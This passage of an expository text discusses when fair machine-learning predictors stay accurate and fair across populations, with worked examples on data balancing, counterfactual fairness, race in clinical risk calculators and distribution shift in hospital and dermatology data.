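### Is it enough to balance the data?

The weighted method first makes A and Y independent in the training data. Many analysts do only this step, either by reweighting people or by discarding some from the larger groups. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether this balancing is enough depends on the causal graph.

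Balancing works for anti-causal data with a purely spurious association. In the balanced data, A carries no information about Y, so a model does not need A to predict Y accurately. In one experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as above or below 5, and A was the colour of a strip of noise added to the image. The other experiments changed the causal graph. The third column of the table gives accuracy in a population where A and Y are independent, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of A and Y.

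| Training data | Accuracy in training population | Accuracy without the association | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits, balanced, with another attribute also associated with Y | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, balanced, with a colour that depends on both A and Y | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Review helpfulness (causal), balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

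In the third row, balancing A left the other attribute's association with Y intact, and the model used that instead. In the fourth row, the association was not purely spurious, because the colour carried information about the digit as well as A.

In the causal task, accuracy was stable but low. Balancing can create a new association in causal data. For example, suppose half of each group has W = 1, so W and A are independent. The outcome Y occurs for 90% of people with W = 1 and A = 1, 50% of those with only one of the two, and 10% of those with neither. After reweighting to make Y and A independent, 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 have W = 1. A penalty for demographic parity would now discourage the model from using W, which it should keep. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the marginal penalty without balancing for this graph.

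In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that balancing performed well in a larger comparison. They study provenance shift, a change in how the outcome relates to the source of the data. For example, a model might detect mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals, where one hospital's notes were chosen because they often mention it. If that hospital later sends ordinary notes, the model will overestimate drug abuse in them. Taking the source as A, they prove that a counterfactually fair predictor's loss stays constant under such a change if P(Y) stays the same and the predictor satisfies equalized odds, as it does in anti-causal data.

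They compared 18 training methods on six text datasets. In training, the outcome occurred in about 20% of one group and 80% of the other, and in the main test these rates were reversed. The first results column averages three datasets in which A was the source of the text. The other two columns are for sex, when predicting patients' deaths from clinical notes, and race, when detecting hateful comments. All figures are accuracy in the worst group.

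| Training method | Source (average) | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 28% | 51% |
| Balancing by repeating records | 64% | 46% | 67% |
| Balancing by discarding records | 65% | 51% | 72% |
| Group DRO | 57% | 28% | 52% |
| Adversarial training for equalized odds | 56% | 31% | 50% |

The last method trains a second network to guess A among people with the same outcome, and trains the first network to prevent this. The method is meant to produce the independence the theory requires, but it did little better than ordinary training. A theorem about the ideal predictor does not guarantee that a particular training method will find it.

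Tan and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy in the training population was a poor predictor of accuracy after the shift. The strength of the association in the test data was a much better one, explaining 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three source datasets. Before using a model, an analyst can therefore resample the available data to vary the strength of the association and see how quickly accuracy falls.

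### The most accurate predictor in an unbiased population

Anthis and Veitch consider a single target population, in which A gives no information about Y beyond what W provides. The training data come from this population but have one of the three defects described earlier: selection on predictors, selection on the label or measurement error. They ask whether the best fair predictor on the defective data is also the most accurate of all predictors in the target population.

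The fair predictor is also the robust one under selection on predictors, because whether a person enters the data depends on W and A, so the outcome rate among people with the same W does not change. Under selection on the label, the theorem also requires the overall outcome rate to be the same in the training data and the target. There is no general guarantee under measurement error, because the predictor learns to predict recorded outcomes rather than true ones.

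The earlier example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why the conditions differ. The true risk is 40% for people with W = 1 and 10% for the rest. The table gives the best fair predictions after each distortion of group 0's records.

| Distortion in group 0 | Prediction for W = 1 | Prediction for W = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people with W = 1 are missing | 40% | 10% |
| Half of the people with the outcome are missing | 33% | 7.7% |
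| Half of the outcomes go unrecorded | 30% | 7.5% |

In the second row, selection has lowered the overall outcome rate from 25% to 20%, so the condition on the overall rate fails. An analyst who knew the true rate could restore the predictions of 40% and 10% by multiplying the odds of each prediction by 4/3. Selection on the label usually changes the outcome rate, so applying the theorem will often require such a correction. In the last row, the predictor still ranks people correctly, but to correct its probabilities the analyst would need to know how many outcomes went unrecorded.

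### Averaging over the protected attribute

Anthis and Veitch build a fair predictor without identifying W by using the same kind of average as the discrimination-free insurance price. They fit the most accurate predictor f(X, A), then average f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) for each new person, weighted by the groups' shares of the target population. If the association is purely spurious, f depends only on W and A, so the average varies only with W. Zhou and colleagues also average over A, but they replace the covariates with their counterfactual values, which requires a causal model. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a variant that averages a person's actual and counterfactual representations before making a single prediction.

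The method is easy to use because it leaves the covariates unchanged, but it relies on the association being purely spurious. It fails in the red-car example, where the averaged prediction, X − 0.5, still changes with race.

The average can be fair without being the best fair prediction. In the hospital example, a model that uses both the shadow and the group gives a patient with the shadow a 97% chance of disease in group 1 and a 31% chance in group 0. With equal groups, the average is 64%, but the correct figure in the unbiased population is 80%. For a patient without the shadow, the average is 36% instead of 20%. The hospital would still make the right treatment decisions with a cutoff of 50%, but a cutoff of 70% would wrongly exclude patients with the shadow.

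Anthis and Veitch tried the method on the Adult dataset, census records that researchers use to predict whether people have high incomes. They assigned a made-up protected attribute at random to half of the people and changed the recorded race of most of that half, so the attribute affected a covariate but not income. They then introduced each of the three defects and compared the predictors' accuracy on the original, unbiased data.

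| Defect in training data | X and A | X only (unawareness) | Fair average | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.31% | 81.14% | 82.04% | 86.74% |
| Selection on the label | 85.66% | 86.52% | 86.63% | 86.55% |
| Selection on predictors | 87.00% | 86.98% | 86.99% | 86.80% |

Under measurement error, the fair average was less accurate than the predictor using X and A by 5.9 points on the defective data, but more accurate by 1.7 points on the unbiased data. It was still 4.7 points less accurate than a predictor trained on unbiased data, because it had learned from the wrong outcomes. Under selection on the label, it beat the predictor using X and A by about one point, and leaving out A achieved most of that gain. Selection on predictors made almost no difference, since A adds nothing to W even in the selected data.

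The fair average also satisfied the group measure that the theory predicts for each defect, to within half a percentage point. It missed each of the other measures by at least 7.9 points. This checks the mathematics but is not evidence about real discrimination, because the made-up attribute was designed to satisfy the assumptions.

### Robustness to a change of group

The methods so far find a fair predictor and then assess how it performs in other populations. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) starts with robustness and builds fairness into it. Its method chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss over all populations within a distance δ of the training data. The distance between two populations depends on how much people's covariates would have to change to turn one into the other.

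Ordinary distances would count a change in race, and any resulting change in income, as a real difference between people. Ehyaei and colleagues instead use a structural causal model to calculate each person's counterfactual twin, the same person in another group, and set the distance between the two to zero. The worst-case population can then replace anyone with their twin at no cost. For linear causal models and losses such as absolute error, the worst-case loss is

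average over people of (the highest loss among the person and their twins) + δ × (a penalty on the predictor's weights).

Suppose a person's outcome is 4, and the predictor gives 4 to that person but 5 to their twin. Ordinary training counts no error, but this method counts an error of 1. Predicting 4 for both would give no error under either method. The first term therefore encourages counterfactual fairness but does not guarantee it, since some unfairness may reduce the loss for other people. The method would have to remove A's overall effect completely only if A could vary without limit.

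The calculation gives the twin the same outcome as the actual person. This is reasonable if A does not affect Y, as in the hospital example. If employer discrimination makes people default, a twin in the other group might have repaid, and the method would then penalize the predictor for errors measured against the wrong outcome.

Ehyaei and colleagues ran experiments on the Adult data, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and simulated data. They measured how often a person would receive a different decision from someone at almost zero distance, including a twin. Their method had the lowest rate of the four they compared, with slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training. For the real data, they calculated distances using linear causal models fitted to the data, so the fairness results depend on those models. The main experiments did not test accuracy in a different population, which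 robust optimization is meant to provide.

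## When do fairness and robustness call for different covariates?

Robustness allows any covariate whose relation to the outcome is stable, while counterfactual fairness allows any covariate that the protected attribute A does not affect. They therefore disagree about a covariate that A affects but whose relation to the outcome is stable, and about one that A does not affect but whose relation to the outcome is unstable.

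| | Relation to Y is stable | Relation to Y changes |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not affect the covariate** | Disease-specific finding on an X-ray: both allow it | Scanner type tied to one hospital: only counterfactual fairness allows it |
| **A affects the covariate** | Blood pressure shaped by social conditions: only robustness allows it as it stands | Sex-linked anatomy in a skewed sample: neither allows it |

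Pneumonia leaves a cloudy patch on the X-rays of both men and women at any hospital, so fairness and robustness both allow a predictor to use it. Breast tissue also shows on an X-ray, and it predicts pneumonia in records where most of the pneumonia patients are women. Fairness excludes it because it reveals sex, and robustness excludes it because the sex ratio among pneumonia patients may differ in another hospital's records.

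Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, and in its records, images from that scanner usually show pneumonia. If men and women are equally likely to need the portable scanner, a model that relies on the type of scanner is counterfactually fair with respect to sex. In a clinic that owns only portable scanners, the same model would predict pneumonia for everybody.

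Makar and D'Amour use blood pressure to illustrate the limits of their results. A protected attribute can affect people's living conditions, which affect blood pressure and hence heart disease. If high blood pressure damages the heart equally in both groups and in every city, then blood pressure is a stable predictor of heart disease even though the protected attribute influences it.

The table simplifies by taking one covariate at a time. A counterfactually fair predictor may use blood pressure if it cancels A's influence, and stability depends on the whole set of inputs. For example, if race also affected heart disease other than through blood pressure, a change in the mix of groups would make blood pressure unstable unless the predictor also used race.

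### What it costs to remove a stable cause

Let X be blood pressure, measured from a baseline, and let Y be the severity of heart disease:

X = A + N and Y = X + noise.

N is the part of blood pressure that A does not affect. N and the noise both average zero and do not depend on A. No predictor can avoid the error from the noise, so the comparison covers only the squared error beyond it.

A predictor that uses X has no excess error in any population, because Y − X is always just the noise. A counterfactually fair predictor can use N, which the hospital calculates as X − A, plus a constant. If 20% of people in the training population have A = 1, the best constant is 0.2, the average of A. The prediction N + 0.2 is then 0.8 too low for people with A = 1 and 0.2 too high for the rest, so the excess error is

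0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16.

In a population where 80% have A = 1, the same predictor has an excess error of 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.52.

| Share with A = 1 | Predict with X | Fair predictor from the 20% population | Fair predictor refitted to this population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

In the last row, 0.36 of the 0.52 arises because the constant is out of date. A hospital that knew the new mix of groups could eliminate that part by predicting N + 0.8. The other 0.16 results from the fairness requirement itself, and new data can't reduce it.

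This result does not contradict the theorems of Veitch and colleagues, which assume that the distribution of Y stays fixed. Here the average of Y rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Many real demographic shifts would also change the average of Y. For example, if a disadvantaged group has a higher rate of heart disease and becomes a larger share of the population, heart disease becomes more common overall.

The two predictors also differ in calibration. Because A affects Y only through X, both groups have the same average outcome among people with the same X. But among people with the same N, those with A = 1 have outcomes worse by 1 on average. A doctor who saw only the fair score would treat patients with the same N alike, although those with A = 1 were sicker on average.

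### Why demographic parity conflicts with the best risk-invariant predictor

In the blood-pressure example, N + 0.2 has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity as well as counterfactual fairness, but not robustness. Makar and D'Amour prove that in anti-causal data, where the disease produces the covariates, the best risk-invariant predictor can be counterfactually fair and still violate demographic parity.

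1. The best risk-invariant predictor is E[Y | W], where W is the trace of the disease that A does not affect.
2. Among people with the same outcome, W is independent of A. The average prediction for people with outcome y is therefore the same in both groups. Call it m₀ for healthy people and m₁ for people with the disease.
3. The average prediction in group a weights these two numbers by how common each outcome is in that group: m₀ × P(Y=0 | A=a) + m₁ × P(Y=1 | A=a).
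4. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a gap of (m₁ − m₀) × [P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0)].

The gap is nonzero, and the predictor therefore violates demographic parity, unless the trace carries no information about the disease, so that m₁ = m₀, or both groups have the same disease rate.

In the earlier hospital example, a shadow on the scan raises the predicted risk from 20% to 80%. The average prediction is 68% for patients with the disease and 32% for healthy patients. In the training records, 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 have the disease, so the average prediction is 64% for group 1 and 36% for group 0.

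To equalize those averages, the hospital would have to use the shadow less or adjust the predictions by group, as the network trained for demographic parity did in Makar and D'Amour's X-ray study. The conflict depends on the causal structure. Demographic parity can be compatible with robustness when the covariates cause the outcome and a common cause links A to Y.

### Which proxies survive a change of population?

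A proxy is by definition a descendant of A, so the only open question is whether its relation to Y is stable. That depends on how the proxy comes to predict Y.

Suppose a lender sees applicants' names, and 90% of each group have a name typical of that group. The groups are equal in size, and 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 default. Applicants with names typical of group 1 then default 28% of the time and the others 12%. In a new city where both groups default 20% of the time, the name says nothing about default, and predictions based on it are wrong by 8 percentage points in each direction. The name predicted default only through the association between race and default, which has changed. An analyst concerned with proxy discrimination and one concerned with robustness would both drop it. (If only the mix of groups had changed, a name could still help a lender that may not use race, for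 the same reason that race itself would.)

The home insurer discussed earlier used postcode to predict floods, which was proxy discrimination in the causal sense. Suppose that each year 4% of homes in low-lying postcodes flood and 1% of homes elsewhere, whoever lives in them. The relation between postcode and flooding then stays the same when people move. A predictor chosen for robustness would therefore keep postcode. If half of the homes are low-lying, an insurer that stops using postcode must treat every home as having a 2.5% risk.

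Prince and Schwarcz's legal test depends on whether a proxy still predicts the outcome once race is in the model. It would reject the name and keep the postcode, as robustness does. But it is not a complete test of stability, because a proxy may keep its predictive power by sharing an unrecorded cause with the outcome, such as inherited wealth, and that association can change from city to city.

### A stable relation may be a stable injustice

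Robustness requires only that the relation between X and Y persist, however it arose. Suppose living conditions are twice as unequal in a new city, so that X = 2A + N. Blood pressure still predicts heart disease with no excess error. The same holds however large A's effect on X becomes, so a predictor that uses X passes the robustness test.

Income therefore remains an acceptable input for a lender, however severely employers discriminate. Kusner and colleagues reject that conclusion because the arrow from A to default may result from "a world that punishes individuals" for something they can't control. If the same discrimination occurs everywhere, testing the model in more cities will only confirm that the relation is stable.

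The recorded outcome may itself come from unequal treatment. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained neural networks with and without race on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The other inputs included age, vital signs and the patient's main complaint. Both versions were 76.8% accurate. On average, adding race raised the predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients.

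The outcome here is a past decision to admit someone, not the patient's need for a bed. If doctors admitted Black and Hispanic patients too rarely, race would help predict those decisions, and a hospital that relied on the predictions would repeat the pattern. The data cannot show how much of the difference came from unequal care and how much from differences in illness that are missing from the records. But they do show that comparing a model's accuracy with and without race can miss a systematic change in how the model treats each group.

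### When ignoring a real cause harms the disadvantaged group

The opposite reply is that the fair prediction, N + 0.2, understates severity by 0.8 for people with A = 1. If a high prediction leads to treatment, this group receives too little care, because its members are still ill from the unjust conditions whose effects were removed from the prediction.

Lung function tests give both replies some support. A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out, and a reference equation estimates the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The score compares the two. On average, Black Americans have lower measured volumes than White Americans. The 2012 international equations use a separate standard for each racial group, which removes the average difference from the score, much as N removes A's effect from X. The revised 2022 equations use one averaged standard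 for everyone, so the difference stays in the score.

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reviews studies that compared both kinds of score with later outcomes. Black and White patients with the same measured lung volume had the same risk of death, so raw volumes and scores from a single standard are roughly calibrated, unlike race-specific scores. If polluted air or dangerous work has damaged people's lungs, a race-specific standard counts the damage as normal and may delay a diagnosis.

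In hiring, the same adjustment can protect Black applicants. The American cotton dust standard of 1978 required a race-specific factor so that employers would not reject Black applicants for low lung volumes. A low score gets a patient treatment but loses an applicant a job, so an adjustment that raises the score harms the patient and helps the applicant. Adibi and Sadatsafavi consider the averaged standard appropriate for clinical care but warn that it may be inequitable in some other uses. Their distinction is more useful than a general rule about race because it identifies who is harmed by each error.

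Even the averaged standard makes an implicit assumption about causes. Suppose the race-specific standards for two adults of the same age, sex and height are 3.0 litres for a Black adult and 3.5 for a White one. An averaged standard of 3.31 litres is 62% of the way from the lower figure to the higher, so it treats 62% of the gap as a deficit and the rest as normal. Adibi and Sadatsafavi found that the 2022 equations imply this 62% share for Black adults in American survey data, but they present it as a description of the equations, not an estimate of the true share. An earlier study by Adibi and others attributed only 26.3% of the gap to social conditions. If that estimate is correct, the averaged standard will classify some healthy Black adults as impaired.

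They also warn against choosing between the standards by predictive accuracy. A deliberately crude standard that assigned everyone the same healthy volume predicted death within ten years better (AUC 0.787) than the averaged standard (0.640) or the race-specific one (0.604). Lung volume declines with age, so a score that ignores age reflects the risk of dying from old age, which doesn't help diagnose lung disease.

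### What happens when doctors leave race out?

Adibi and Sadatsafavi count at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed it from standards or calculators for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery and osteoporotic fractures because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved groups.

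*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much patients would lose if predictions left out race. It averaged the predictions of three established models over race, weighting by how common each group is among people with the same other risk factors. The race-free predictions understated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overstated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. The table shows how much this affected decisions and health. One unit of benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease or will develop it, and the benefits shown are net of the costs of intervening.

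| Disease | People who get the same recommendation either way | Benefit of the race-free model per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Including race adds little benefit because it mostly changes recommendations for people close to the threshold, where treatment does little more good than harm. Doctors consider statins, which lower cholesterol, when cardiovascular risk reaches 7.5%, so Coots and colleagues set the harm of treatment at 0.075 units. A patient with a true risk of 8% who goes untreated because the model gives 7% loses only 0.08 − 0.075 = 0.005 units.

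The loss grows when care is scarce. If only people with a predicted risk above 12% could get statins, a patient with a true risk of 13% whose predicted risk fell below the cutoff would lose 0.055 units, eleven times as much. Using race would then give Black patients about 80 extra units per 10,000 people. These figures assume that the original models are correct, and a race-free model trained from scratch might do better by using other covariates.

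PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association, is such a model. It omits race and accepts a zip-code measure of deprivation as an optional input. In Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025), Khan, who helped develop PREVENT, acknowledges the concern that it may underestimate risk for people who face more heart disease because of racism.

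The evidence so far partly supports that concern. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found the equations accurate overall among American veterans, with some variation by race and ethnicity. The study used the calibration slope, which is 1 when observed risk rises in step with predicted risk. The slope was 1.09 for all veterans and 1.29 for Black veterans. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) cites this difference as a sign that the equations underpredict risk for Black veterans. PREVENT still did better than the older equations, which include race. Those had a slope of 0.51 and greatly overpredicted disease of the arteries.

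Adding race back may not correct the error. Hong (2026) reports in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice* that the PREVENT equations modestly underestimated risk among patients at Duke University's hospitals, and that adapting them locally barely helped. Harris and colleagues report that adding race and social factors there made no material difference.

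Harris and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that the equations don't transfer between populations. A person who dies of another cause can no longer have a heart attack, so the equations must allow for other deaths, which they treat as one category. Cancer dominates that category in the general population, but overdose, suicide and injury account for more of it among veterans and poorer patients. The allowance is then wrong for those groups, and rescaling the predictions can't fix it. This explanation fits the pattern, but unmeasured risk factors could too, and nobody has yet tested it by separating the causes of death.

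Neighbourhood measures have only partly substituted for race. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (2025) found that switching to PREVENT reduced estimated risk most for Black patients, and that including the deprivation measure only partly closed the difference. Patients may not prefer neighbourhood measures to race, either. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 75.3% were comfortable with a clinical calculator using race or ethnicity, but only 47.1% were comfortable with one using a postcode.

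Most of these comparisons test unawareness, since they drop race but leave its descendants in the model. Counterfactual fairness would require a much larger change. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026), 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Removing race from the model would lower the prediction for an average Black patient by only about 3 percentage points, because the other predictors account for most of the difference. If race caused the whole 15-point gap, a counterfactually fair score would have to remove all of it, and would understate Black patients' risk far more than a race-free model does.

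A race term can also cause the harm its supporters want to prevent. Early kidney equations included a race term that overestimated kidney function in Black patients and so delayed their care, according to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025). *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) compared the old and new equations in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The race-free equation detected slightly more kidney disease among people of African descent and left estimates of cardiovascular risk almost unchanged.

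Better fairness statistics do not guarantee better care. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish child under two needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. Its developers replaced race with the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever. This narrowed the racial gap in the share of infected children the calculator flagged.

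Compared with the old version, the new one added a catheter recommendation for 27 of 112 Black children and removed it for 7. Among 180 other children, it added 8 recommendations and removed 35. Anderson and colleagues then combined the predictions with the value of each possible result for the child, and found no significant change in the average value or the gap between groups. They based those values on what insurers or patients might pay, so the calculation may miss pain or lasting harm that does not appear in a bill.

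## Does a predictor that is fair in one population stay fair in another?

A counterfactually fair predictor stays fair in a new population if the protected attribute affects its inputs in the same way there. Its accuracy depends instead on whether the inputs have the same relation to the outcome, so a predictor can stay fair but lose accuracy, or the reverse.

### When race affects an input differently

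The insurer in the red-car example predicts accidents with (γ/β)(X − αA), which equals γU in the population where it learned the coefficients. Suppose that in a new city race affects the taste for red cars by a different amount, α′, so that X = α′A + βU. With the old coefficients, the prediction becomes

(γ/β)(α′A + βU − αA) = γU + (γ/β)(α′ − α)A.

The last term changes with race, so the predictor is unfair again. If only the mix of groups or the distribution of aggressiveness changes, the equation for X stays the same and the prediction is still γU.

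In the table, all the old coefficients are 1, so the predictor is X − A. The groups are equal in size except where the mix changes, and U has mean 0 and variance 1 except where its distribution changes.

| What changes in the new city | Prediction | Effect of changing A from 0 to 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of groups, or distribution of U | U | 0 | 0 |
| Race affects the taste for red cars twice as much | U + A | 1 | 0.5 |
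| Race no longer affects the taste for red cars | U − A | −1 | 0.5 |
| Aggressiveness affects the taste for red cars twice as much | 2U | 0 | 1 |
| Aggressiveness causes twice as many accidents | U | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the insurer subtracts an effect that no longer exists, and this correction makes the predictor unfair. A model that left race out and predicted 0.8X would have become fair in that city. In the last two rows, the predictor is fair but inaccurate.

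A predictor can become unfair in a new population without becoming less accurate. For example, a lender might predict default from income alone. If employers in the lender's old city pay both racial groups equally, the score is counterfactually fair there. If employers in the new city pay one group less, and default still depends only on income, the score is as accurate as before but now changes with race. Checking only accuracy would not reveal this change.

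A predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is safer, because it becomes unfair only if A starts to affect one of them.

Before it has any accident records from the new city, the insurer can check for a changed effect by comparing the groups' average taste for red cars. Suppose the difference is 2, up from 1. If race now has twice the effect on this taste, the insurer should subtract 2A. If instead the drivers from group 1 who moved to this city are more aggressive by 1 on average, X − A is still correct and subtracting 2A would be unfair. Both explanations fit the same records of race and car colour. Accident records would distinguish them if race has no other effect on accidents, since the groups would have equal accident rates only under the first explanation.

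The problem has no general solution without any data from the new population. Singh and colleagues prove this with a similar example, in which the gap between the groups' average predictions depends on how much A's effect has changed, and the old records contain no information about that change.

### Why group measures can break on their own

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration can all fail in a new population even if the predictor and A's effect on its inputs stay the same. Suppose a model is moved from one hospital to another. It detects 90% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, regardless of sex. In both hospitals, 20% of men and 20% of women have the disease. In the old hospital, half of the men's cases and half of the women's are severe. The new hospital receives men mainly as emergencies and women mainly through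 screening, so 80% of the men's cases are severe but only 20% of the women's.

| | Old hospital, both sexes | New hospital, men | New hospital, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases detected | 70% | 82% | 58% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 22% | 24% | 20% |
| Share of flagged patients with the disease | 64% | 67% | 59% |

The model treats women and men with mild cases identically, and changing a patient's sex would not change the scan. An auditor who saw only these figures could not tell whether the model had begun to respond to sex.

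Singh and colleagues give conditions under which the gaps carry over. C is again the context, here the hospital. The demographic parity gap stays the same if the inputs are independent of C given A, and the equalized odds gap does if they are independent of C given both A and Y. The example violates the second condition, because scans of women with the disease look different in the two hospitals.

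### Estimating fairness before the outcomes are known

Suppose a lender has covariates from applicants in the new city but does not yet know who will repay. Singh and colleagues show that the lender can still find the most accurate fair predictor for that city, among those that use a chosen set of inputs, if the inputs pass the stability test, Y ⊥ C given the inputs, and meet the condition above for the chosen fairness measure. The lender then proceeds as follows.

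1. Weight each old record by P(inputs | new city) / P(inputs | old city). A classifier trained to tell the two cities' applicants apart can supply this ratio.
2. Choose the predictor with the lowest weighted error on the old records, among those whose fairness gap on the unweighted old records is small enough.

For example, suppose a predictor is wrong for 22.5% of group 0 and 8.5% of group 1. In the old city the groups are of equal size, so the overall error rate is 15.5%. If the only change in the new city is that group 1 makes up 80% of applicants, group 1's records get a weight of 1.6 and group 0's get 0.4. The lender should then expect an error rate of 11.3% in the new city and the same fairness gap as before.

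The conditions rule out many realistic changes. If employers in the new city pay one group less and income affects default, income cannot meet the conditions, and leaving it out makes the relation between the remaining inputs and default unstable. The lender can test only the condition for demographic parity without outcomes from the new city.

A lender with no data from the new city can train on the old records without weights. Singh and colleagues state that the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case error of any fair predictor across all populations that meet the two conditions. Their theorem covers demographic parity and equal error rates for one of the two outcomes, but not full equalized odds. In the proof, they construct a population in which the discarded covariates carry no information, so no predictor gains by using them.

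This guarantee is too broad, because the best compromise between two groups depends on their sizes. Suppose one fair rule is wrong for 10% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, and another is wrong for 20% of each. If group 1 makes up 10% of the old records, training selects the first rule, whose overall error is 12%. In a city where group 1 makes up 90% of applicants, the first rule is wrong for 28% of applicants and the second for 20%, although both conditions still hold. The guarantee holds if the mix of inputs stays the same.

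Singh and colleagues extend the method to counterfactual fairness by allowing only non-descendants of A that pass the stability test. The lender then makes no compromise between groups, so the objection does not arise. But suitable inputs may not exist, because if the mix of groups changes and A affects the outcome Y, only A or its descendants can block the path from C through A to Y, and the method excludes them.

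Choosing inputs for stability alone can make a predictor less fair. In the simulated flu example, the stable predictor violated equalized odds more than the ordinary one did. Limiting the violation during training corrected this with little loss of accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also predicted acute kidney injury from 24,852 intensive-care stays at one hospital. They created the shift by reducing the share of women in the training data from 40% to 25% and deleting the results of an informative blood test for half of the patients in the test set. The stable predictor does not use the blood test. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a model finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms.

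| Inputs | Equalized odds limit in training | Largest violation | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| Without the blood test | No | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| All | Yes | 0.019 | 0.620 |
| Without the blood test | Yes | 0.019 | 0.645 |

The equalized odds constraint halved the violation whether or not the model used the unstable test. Stable inputs improved accuracy here but barely affected fairness. Singh and colleagues filled in missing results with the average, which partly affects the accuracy figures. The experiment was also a mild test, and they planned to repeat it across several hospitals.

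### When several mechanisms change at once

Schrouff and colleagues studied naturally occurring shifts. They trained the skin-condition model described earlier on 12,024 cases from 17 American sites. The table shows how often the model's top three guesses included the correct condition, in American test cases and in two other populations.

| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
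|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

An auditor in the United States would have found a gap of about 1 point between age groups and could reasonably have called the model fair. The age gap was 13 points in Colombia and 21 in the skin cancer clinics of Australia and New Zealand. The gap between men and women stayed at about 1 point in Colombia, so a model can stay fair for one attribute but not another when the population changes.

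To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues used the reweighting tests described earlier. Photographs contain too much detail to compare directly, so they compared the outputs of a model trained to recognise conditions. They first checked the tests on American data alone. Random splits of that data produced false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. When they removed some young acne patients, the tests detected the changes in age and acne but no change in the photographs.

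Age, disease rates and photographs all differed between the American and Colombian data, so remedies designed for a single change fail. An analyst can correct for new disease rates if photographs of each condition look the same as before, but here they looked different. Methods that correct for new photographs usually require disease rates to stay the same, but among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the American data, while actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage, was more common in the Colombian data.

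The second study used health records from a single Boston hospital. The researchers trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive-care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in two cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 were worse off than other age groups in the general units and better off in the cardiac units. The gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7 points.

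The tests found direct changes in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments. They found no significant change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in the outcome, once its causes were balanced. Even so, Singh and colleagues' method would have left the model with no inputs. Schrouff and colleagues attribute the pattern to the reason for admission, which the model did not have. That reason differs between general and cardiac units and influences almost everything else in the record.

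They then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units.

| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | about 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Largest accuracy gap | 7 points | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 11.4 points |

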